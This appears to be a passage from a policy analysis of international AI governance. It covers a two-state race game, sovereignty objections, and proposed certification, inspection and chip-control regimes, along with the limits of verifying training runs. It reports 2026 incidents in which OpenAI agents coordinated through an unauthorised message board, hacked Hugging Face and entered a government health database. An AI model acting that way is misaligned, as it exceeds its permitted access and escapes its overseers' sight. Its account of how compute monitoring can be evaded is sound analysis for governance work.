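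Companies find it easier to publish a safety framework than to delay a profitable model. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was keeping them. No official body had the job of deciding who was right, and the company faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, from general release in 2026, but it had its own safety policy before Seoul and might have made the same choice without the summit.

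The Seoul commitments also do little to constrain the Chinese developers whose model weights spread most widely. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Zhipu did, but it was not among the twelve companies METR listed.

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives small and large ministries the same summary of the evidence. Britain announced its safety institute at about the same time, and other countries followed. The joint tests would probably not have happened without these institutes and the network between them. These tests have improved evaluation methods, but nobody has shown that they led a developer to delay or withdraw a model.

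No change in a developer's conduct can yet be traced to the Council of Europe convention, the UN panel or the autumn 2026 initiatives. The newest initiatives are only a few weeks old, which is too soon to judge them. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors came days after it signed the Paris Call, but Altman had already promised such access in September. The declaration's public repository will be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have put their test results in it.

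## Why states hold back from binding agreements

Most agreements governments have made on AI let a state or company walk away without penalty. Governments may refuse to bind themselves because each fears that others would profit from its restraint, even though they know how to write treaties with real duties and many leaders say that frontier AI is dangerous.

### A game between two states

In a hypothetical game, two states each decide whether to slow frontier AI development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with State A's first.

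| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B slows down, state A gets 3 points by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 point by slowing down and 2 by racing. A gains a point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a state that trusts the other's promise still gains a point by breaking its own.

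Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a hurried project is more likely to cause an accident that hurts both states. If A expects B to slow down, A does better by slowing down too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Slowing down together is now stable, but so is racing together, because a state that slows down alone still gets 1 instead of 2.

A's choice depends on *p*, the probability that B will slow down:

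- Slowing down is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

If *p* is the chance that a government's rival slows down, then slowing down is worth more than racing only when 1.5*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A government that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will slow down will race, even though it would rather they both slowed down.

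The accident could also hurt the state that slowed down. If that state's payoff fell from 1 to 0.5, A would have to be more than 75 percent sure that B would slow down too. A danger that crosses borders can therefore make a state less willing to slow down first.

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, lowers how confident a state must be that the other will slow down before it is worth slowing down itself. Suppose each state has an even chance of catching the other racing in time to race as well, in which case both get 2. A state that slows down against a racing rival gets 1.5 on average, and a state that races against a slowing rival gets 2.25. If *p* is the probability that the other state slows down, slowing down is worth 1.5 + 1.5*p* and racing is worth 2 + 0.25*p*, so *p* only has to be above 40 percent. With an 80 percent chance of detection, the threshold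 falls to about 18 percent.

Verification can sustain cooperation even in the original game, where racing alone is worth 4. A state caught cheating gets 2, so if its partner slows down, cheating is worth less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too once the chance of detection passes one-half. But detection has to come early, because a state that discovers the cheating too late to catch up still gets 1.

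### Chatham House's argument

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that rivalry, weak institutions and private control of information currently make binding cooperation on AI nearly impossible.

The United States and China both hope to build a "superintelligence" that would give the winner an advantage its rival could not match. In the game, this raises the value of racing alone. A state that is ahead may also expect to win an open race. If that race were worth 3.5 to the leader, it would reject a joint slowdown worth 3, even with perfect verification. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Beijing would therefore be refusing some of the checks that could make its promises believable.

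International institutions are poorly placed to break this deadlock. The UN generally cannot overrule its members on technology, and it usually decides by consensus, which favours the weakest text that everyone will accept. The United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate agreements. National bodies are small compared with the companies they examine. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than a leading developer spends in a week.

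Companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and regulators largely rely on what the companies report. Governments that cannot measure the danger themselves will struggle to agree on whether the payoff from racing while others hold back is 4 or 2.5, and therefore on which game describes their situation.

Chatham House also expects companies to resist costly oversight, but that has partly changed since the paper came out in March 2026. In September, the heads of several AI companies asked the UN to set controls on the technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their requests would be more convincing if they also released the evidence. Anthropic, for example, later removed most of the key evidence from METR's public assessment of its research.

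Chatham House concludes that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The crisis might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, or an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response.

### Agreements after disasters, and before them

Within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents quickly and the other on helping one another afterwards. Chatham House attributes this success partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed and gave governments a place to negotiate. However, the conventions were modest and gave no outsider the right to shut down a dangerous reactor.

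The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international board to monitor financial stability. The major economies were all suffering at once, their governments broadly understood why, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

Other disasters led to much less international action. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and caused about $8 billion in damage. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but almost nothing changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem or a plan for it. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the Pandemic Agreement that followed has no binding commitment to share them fairly.

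AI had a small crisis in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board hacked Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

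None of this placed a binding limit on any developer. That fits Chatham House's argument, but the incidents are a weak test of it because they did little lasting damage and their victims were not the governments whose consent matters most.

Chatham House says international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. But its three detailed cases all begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often states agree without one. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had stationed one there. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people before armies had used them widely, and China and the United States later joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica two years earlier, but most of the skin cancers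 they feared were still decades away.

States gave up fairly little in all three cases. Bombs in orbit and blinding lasers had limited military value, and chemical companies were already working on substitutes for the substances that harmed the ozone layer. When a state sees more to gain, it can break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

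Governments could probably agree on narrow AI rules before a disaster if the rules required them to give up little, as the American and Chinese presidents did when they said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's pessimism is more justified for a general limit on frontier models, which would require large sacrifices from both countries. But waiting for a crisis is risky, because political attention fades quickly and a government without a plan may get bad rules or none.

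### Whether voluntary practice hardens into rules

Some writers expect rules to develop from companies' existing practices. Schwab and colleagues describe a view called "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. For example, an insurer or a hospital might refuse to deal with a developer that skipped the usual tests, even if no law required them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects frontier companies' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

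Companies' safety frameworks have partly followed this path, from voluntary policies to legal duties in California and the EU, but legislators made them binding, not market pressure. Ball's own plan also needs a law, because the government would supervise the private bodies that certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

Cooperation between governments can also grow without a treaty. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that focusing on the rivalry between the United States and China hides cooperation in many forums, where countries work on shared problems without demanding identical rules. Such cooperation could give a health ministry, for example, better tools and useful contacts abroad.

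Neither process much changes the choice in the two-state game. A shared testing method helps governments see what a model can do, which is a first step towards verification, but it does not stop a state from racing.

### Sovereignty as an objection

The US government objects to international control in principle as well as on grounds of cost. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026). He describes international efforts as either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination", and warns that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He also argues that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing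 countries.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States evidently objects more to outside authority over its developers than to cooperation, since it takes part in joint testing and has agreed to the incident channel with China.

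Part of this case holds regardless of American interests. Voters can remove a government that passes a bad AI law, but not an international agency. An agency with power over all frontier development would also be an attractive target for any government or company that wanted to control the technology.

The June export order makes the American offer to other countries less convincing. Kratsios had promised them "real AI sovereignty" through American technology that they would own. Four months later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that on 25 June, while Fable was still blocked, the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships instead of building every layer of the technology themselves. US officials can answer that the order dealt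 with a specific security risk and lasted only 18 days. But a partner that needs American consent to keep using a model has much less self-determination than Kratsios claims for the United States.

China says it wants global rules, made through the UN. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) records Ma's view that the world urgently needs a consensus on governing AI. A day later, in a speech the ministry published as *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue as a significant step forward.

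China also appeals to sovereignty, stressing equality between states. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily, 2024, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*). Fu also opposed "discriminatory barriers" that keep developing countries from using new technology on equal terms. China has its own reason to say this, because American chip controls mainly target it. In July 2026 it sent the UN a position paper, which the state newspaper Global Times presented as a call for equal AI sovereignty (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*).

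Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN as long as UN bodies cannot inspect its laboratories. If Chatham House is right about China's view of inspections, that support would not extend to verification. Russia was more direct. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

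### Gaining control by accepting limits

The scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that AI outside human control is a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This suggests a reply to the sovereignty objection. A government that is completely free to write its own AI laws still cannot stop a foreign model from attacking its hospitals. If it accepts a limit in return for the same limit on others, it loses some legal freedom but gains some control over what happens to its people. In the game, each state gives up the option of racing and gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

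EU members have already made a bargain of this kind. Ireland cannot write rules for general-purpose models that contradict the AI Act, and the AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers. In return, Ireland shares the power to fine Google more than €9 billion or order a model off a market of about 450 million people. If Ireland threatened these penalties alone, a developer might leave. Ireland also has a vote on EU law and could leave the Union, as Britain did.

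The bargain fails if the other side cheats and nobody notices in time. A state that slows down while its rival secretly races gets a payoff of 1, less than it would get in an open race.

Binding agreements also fail to increase states' control if the states that matter most stay outside. Suppose the nine governments that signed the Paris Call promised never to allow the training of models above a certain level of hacking ability. American and Chinese developers could keep training such models, so the nine would have limited themselves and gained almost no protection. They would do better to agree on conditions that foreign developers must meet to sell in their joint market.

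A powerful state also gains less from the bargain if it can already get most of what it wants alone. The United States can regulate American developers without another country's consent. But Congress cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory or recall the weights of Kimi K3, so even the United States could gain some control from a reliable agreement with China. Whether that control would be worth giving up its lead depends on how likely its government thinks a serious accident is.

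A weak state has little control to lose, but if other governments write the rules, it may only exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on an international committee. Chatham House notes that after the 2008 crisis, many poorer countries had to accept financial rules they had little part in making.

### Who writes the rules

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania should help write agreements from the start, instead of attending with little influence or signing a finished text.

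Countries were unevenly represented in the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part. Schwab and colleagues report that five were Latin American and the rest were rich members of the OECD. None came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. Only four of the countries that Okolo and Raji study now belong to the OECD, which adopted influential AI principles in 2019: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. UNESCO gives all 194 of its member states a voice, but its recommendation on AI is not binding.

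A government that cannot afford to send experts or test a model gains little from an invitation. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some other countries.

The absence of these governments also affects which risks the rules cover. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists risks such as electronic waste, data centres' water use, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A treaty written by the United States, China and the European Union might omit all of these and deal instead with biological weapons and AI models that escape human control.

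Okolo and Raji see regional cooperation as a way to gain influence. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI and a proposed $60 billion fund. Southeast Asian governments have a common guide to AI governance, and Latin American ones have discussed a regional council. Okolo and Raji also recommend policy centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, funding for delegates' travel, and rotating leadership of international groups. A bloc of 49 countries would be harder to ignore than Kenya alone. But the African declaration does not bind developers, and agreeing on a common position takes time.

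Many of these governments also fear that safety rules will keep the technology from them. Chatham House finds that they often prioritize access to chips, data and computing over making their own rules. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to compute and data is essential.

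States have some reason to fear that a binding agreement would restrict their access to AI. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have limited most countries' imports of advanced chips on security grounds. An international safety rule could have a similar effect, even if that were not its purpose. If only countries with approved testing laboratories could run the most capable models, Kenya might be excluded because it has too few testers, even if its hospitals used the models safely.

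Kratsios and Fu both appeal to this fear, and each represents a country that wants to supply the technology. Yet a single national government imposed the June cut-off, with no international agreement. A treaty could protect access by setting out when a producer state may withdraw a model and whom it must consult first.

Not all developing countries put access before safety. Kenya and South Africa joined the Call for Control, which includes a request for mandatory testing. At the UN in September, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

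The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar conflict by giving developing countries ten extra years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Its members later created a fund to help those countries pay for substitutes, and they restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. An AI agreement would also need many members besides the United States and China, because developers could avoid its limits by renting computing power in a country that had not signed.

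## Proposed international institutions and how each would work

If governments agreed to limit frontier AI, someone would have to write the standards, collect information from developers and decide whether each state was complying. Proposals differ over who should do this and how much authority states should hand over.

### Which tasks need an international body

Not every part of AI policy would benefit equally from an international body. Dennis and colleagues compared nine areas across data, compute and models, and found strong benefits from international work in five:

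- overseeing the companies that rent out compute
- tracing whether content came from AI
- evaluating models
- monitoring incidents
- setting procedures for managing risk

The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. Dennis and colleagues favour national rules or lighter cooperation in these areas.

Their four factors help explain the difference. National oversight of cloud providers is easy to escape because a developer that one provider turns away can rent machines in another country. But Kenya can regulate how a bank's software treats loan applicants without Brazil's agreement.

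The lower rating for chips complicates the case for proposals that rely on controlling them. The rating may be lower because so few countries make advanced chips that they can coordinate without a worldwide body.

None of the five strongest areas requires an international body with the power to ban a model, but some of the designs in the table would go much further than these areas require.

| Design | Who joins | What it learns | What it decides | How it checks | What a violator faces | What a state gives up |
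|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | States | How well each state regulates AI | Minimum standards and which states meet them | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Freedom to have weaker rules |
| Inspection agency | States | What large data centres are doing | Safeguards and whether sites comply | Remote monitoring and visits | A report to members or the UN | Control over who sees sensitive sites |
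| Chip treaty | Chip-producing states, then buyers | Who holds advanced chips | Which states may buy them in bulk | Registry, audits and features in the chips | No new chips | Free choice of customers, or of domestic AI rules |
| Red lines | As many states as possible | Depends on the ban | Which uses and behaviours to forbid | Undecided | Undecided | Freedom to build or use the forbidden systems |
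| Network of institutes | Public institutes, companies and researchers | Test results and incidents | Shared methods and who is competent to test | Members repeat each other's tests | Loss of accreditation | Very little |
| Licensed private certifiers | Developers that volunteer | How developers manage risk | Which developers to certify | The certifiers' own audits | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection | Some everyday regulatory work |

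### Certification enforced through trade

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but if a country falls short of its standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related policies. Airlines therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

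*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To qualify, a state would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use. The rules would not cover military AI.

Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold, which they expected to adjust over time, is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would now cover many models far from the frontier. The data-centre threshold would cover the cluster that SK Telecom used to train A.X K1.

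The organisation would audit whether a state had suitable laws and enough skilled staff to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already audits countries this way and publicly lists weak performers. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 to 76 percent. However, laws against money laundering are easier to pass than to enforce, and the same could be true of AI laws.

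Member states would enforce the rules by refusing products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then be less tempted to leave enforcement to others. But if a state with a very large market left, others might follow.

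A government without its own testers could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Such help has a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train staff after ICAO audited the country in 2016.

Companies would worry about their secrets. In this design only the national regulator would examine a developer closely, while the international auditors would examine the regulator. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the organisation might need to lower its compute threshold, but the developer's government would not want to explain why.

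Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving its technical reasons, though other members might find the recommendation less convincing. Regulators could also compare a model's training compute with its test scores, which would show how efficient the training was without revealing the method.

The aviation comparison does not hold for border checks, because officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, while AI crosses borders as data. A customs officer could not have spotted the Chinese model inside Anysphere's coding tool.

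Powerful countries also broadly agree on aircraft safety, but they compete over frontier AI. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew enormously, but much of this improvement came from better engineering as well as from ICAO.

Most potential members could not easily carry out the trade threat. If the United States stayed outside and Kenya banned American models in response, Kenya would cut its own hospitals off from those models, as Washington did to foreign users in June. Trager and colleagues would let a small group start and admit others later. A group that included the EU could apply more pressure than Kenya alone and give its members' hospitals time to change suppliers.

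The organisation could start without China if its members were willing to use American models instead. Without the United States, it could still write standards and help weak regulators. But few people would believe its threat to ban American AI until members had another supplier they trusted.

### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets nuclear safeguards, inspects sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical help as a blueprint for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an AI agency of this kind in more detail, as one of four connected institutions.

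Belfield starts with national laws that would require a developer to notify its government before a very large training run, assess the risks, protect the weights and let independent experts test the model. An International AI Agency would make these laws consistent and check that states applied them. A separate agreement would control chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project, similar in purpose to the partnership that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose for middle powers. Belfield rates this project above private or purely national ones on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

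The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could monitor data centres remotely. In one method, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres and check a random sample of chips for tampering.

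Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. The AI agency's foundations are also incomplete. National institutes now test models together, but the summits that Belfield hoped would produce safeguards never agreed on risk thresholds.

Critics object that nuclear inspectors deal with physical material, whereas AI is software. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training a frontier model takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity. This answers only part of the objection, because inspectors also need to assess what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the centrifuges nuclear inspectors can count or the isotopes they can measure. An inspector might establish that a company used 50,000 chips for four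 months but still not know whether the resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The agency would also have to inspect the most powerful states. Inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, but AI inspections that exempted the United States and China would miss the main risk. Both countries would fear espionage. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers would have similar reasons to resist.

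Even the IAEA has trouble with determined violators. Its most intrusive inspections are voluntary, so the countries that cause most concern can refuse them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the agency relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to uncover secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. If the agency reports a violation to the UN Security Council, a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. Countries can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

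Belfield considers the IAEA a success despite these failures, and by his count 178 countries belong to it. An imperfect AI agency could be useful too, because in the two-state game a state needed less confidence in its rival if it had a reasonable chance of catching that rival in time.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with the United States and its allies, because rivalry, chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage would keep China out. If the United States did not join, members could inspect American companies' data centres in their own countries, such as those in Ireland, but not the much larger ones in America.

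### One training run under two designs

In a hypothetical case, the members of both institutions have agreed that any training run above 10²⁶ operations needs approval. A company in a non-member state wants to train a model with twice that many operations. Its 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 116 days. Judging by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a larger cluster, the run needs 65 to 90 megawatts of power.

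| Stage | Certification body | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Members can refuse to sell chips to the uncertified state | Can ask for a declaration, which the state can refuse |
| During the run | Has no right to information | Has no right to enter, but can study satellite images and intelligence from members |
| The company sells the model | Members block the model and products made with it | Reports its findings, and members or the Security Council decide what to do |
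| The company publishes the weights | Members can forbid businesses to use the model | Can test the model and warn members |
| The state later joins | Audits the state's regulator before trade resumes | Inspects the data centre and examines the training records |

Neither institution can stop the training run. If the company already has its chips, an export ban will slow its next model but not this one. The agency may notice a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but many data centres look like that.

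The certification body has more influence when the company wants customers. Suppose the company expects to sell $10 billion worth of AI services a year, 70 percent of it in member states. Exclusion from those markets would cost it $7 billion a year in sales, so it would have a strong reason to ask its government to seek certification. It would lose much less if it had built the model for its own country's army or planned to give the weights away.

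The agency would be more useful if the state were already a member. Inspectors could then ask why a data centre with no declared large training run was using its chips around the clock, and they might discover the run before it finished. A certification body would learn about the run only if the national regulator noticed it and chose to report it, or if another member passed on intelligence.

If the non-member state were the United States or China, the agency's report to the Security Council would achieve little because that state could veto any enforcement action. Members of the certification body could still restrict trade, but they would have to accept retaliation and lose access to some of the best models.

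### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA by restricting exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not accept its safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the AI agency's rules. A state that lost access could regain it by complying.

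Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Sellers would then have to record who received each chip, and auditors would make random visits. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

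Later chips could have built-in security features. One would verify a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the computer that sent the signal. Other features could prevent buyers from linking chips into a large cluster, or require several parties to approve a training run before it starts.

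Such a treaty needs few founding members because the critical companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The rules would cover roughly one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so makers of phones and cars could ignore them. However, most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which would complicate a formal treaty.

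The treaty could start without China, but the United States could block it because American companies design most of the chips. China could also keep developing its own chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, and American officials' estimates of Huawei's chips still suggest a large gap. The treaty is possible because of this gap, but the gap also gives China a strong incentive to catch up.

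Buyers might see the agreement as a club of rich countries deciding who may have a valuable technology. People have long criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar inequality. Belfield replies that the chip controls already exist, and that an agreement would at least show excluded countries how to regain access.

That reply depends on what the exporters promise. If the treaty listed only the cases in which they must refuse a sale, a country such as Kenya could build a good regulator and still get no chips. To make the bargain fairer, exporters would have to promise to supply every state that complied, except in defined emergencies. The US government would then lose some of its freedom to decide on sales case by case.

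The comparison with nuclear material is also weak because uranium has few civilian uses, while advanced chips can serve hospitals and film studios as well as weapons laboratories. A state that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to download one that has already been trained.

### What outsiders can check today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes detecting large training runs, since chips and data centres are easier to see than dangerous abilities. An ideal agreement would forbid dangerous AI directly, but the paper considers this impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly to define them.

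| What to check | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Examine sales records and export licences | A worldwide registry that would reveal smuggling |
| Large data centres | Look for buildings and heavy power use | A way to tell from outside what the chips are computing |
| Declared training runs | Read documents, interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Records that a company or state cannot falsify |
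| Evaluation results | Repeat the tests, if the developer gives access | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, and tests that find every dangerous ability |
| Secret training runs | Use intelligence and tip-offs | Reliable detection of small or scattered sites |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the violator.

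The other three rely on equipment. Security features inside chips could record what the chips did, devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, and sensors could measure electricity use. If a data centre used enough power for 100 days of full-speed computing but declared work that needed only 60, its operator would have to explain the other 40.

A trusted computer could then repeat parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched. It would have to keep the company's code and data secret, and both sides would have to believe that nobody had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues think these problems are solvable, but they warn that violators will probably be able to get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

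*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device would compute a short code, called a hash, from all the traffic and record the time. If the traffic were altered afterwards, its hash would no longer match. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. This could expose undeclared work inside a known data centre, but it would not find a secret data centre.

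*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international plans, including Belfield's, depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as compute meters in chips and cryptographic proofs. Political proposals often assume that these tools are ready.

Finding hidden computers is harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring power use, and five include protecting whistleblowers. None assesses whether its methods would still work as dangerous models come to need less compute.

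That omission is serious. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the hypothetical 50,000-chip run would need only 6,250 chips after two years. After four years it would need about 780, below the 1,000-chip threshold that Trager and colleagues propose for a data-centre licence. It would also be smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues designed their methods for, which use thousands of chips for several months.

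A state might also try to hide its computers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could reveal them. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated this before, and it is unclear whether anyone could build such sites on the scale that frontier training requires.

Limits on research would be even harder to verify, because researchers can test some ideas with only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods that might help, divided between finding secret projects, monitoring known organisations, checking declared chips and preventing the technology from spreading.

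A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. The treaty could also limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not train large models.

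This would give states a reason to accept better monitoring, because they could then keep using their chips. But a mistake would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If inspectors wrongly shut down the Irish data centre in the Kenyan example, the medical app would stop working, even though neither Kenya nor India had any control over the monitoring.

### Red lines

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours should never be allowed. Supporters include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese developer Zhipu and several Chinese research institutes. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

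The campaign gives examples of possible bans but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Governments might prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons or chatbots from pretending to be human. They might also ban the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking.

Each ban would need its own method of checking compliance. An inspector can talk to a chatbot to find out whether it claims to be human, but no foreign inspector is likely to see how the United States or China controls its nuclear weapons.

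The ban on hacking agents would be the hardest to define. If a single success against an undefended test network is enough for a model to fall under the ban, Moonshot should not have published Kimi K3's weights. But if the ban covers only models that can defeat a well-defended power company, that test does not show whether Kimi K3 is one of them. A treaty would need a body to choose the test and decide which results put a model under the ban.

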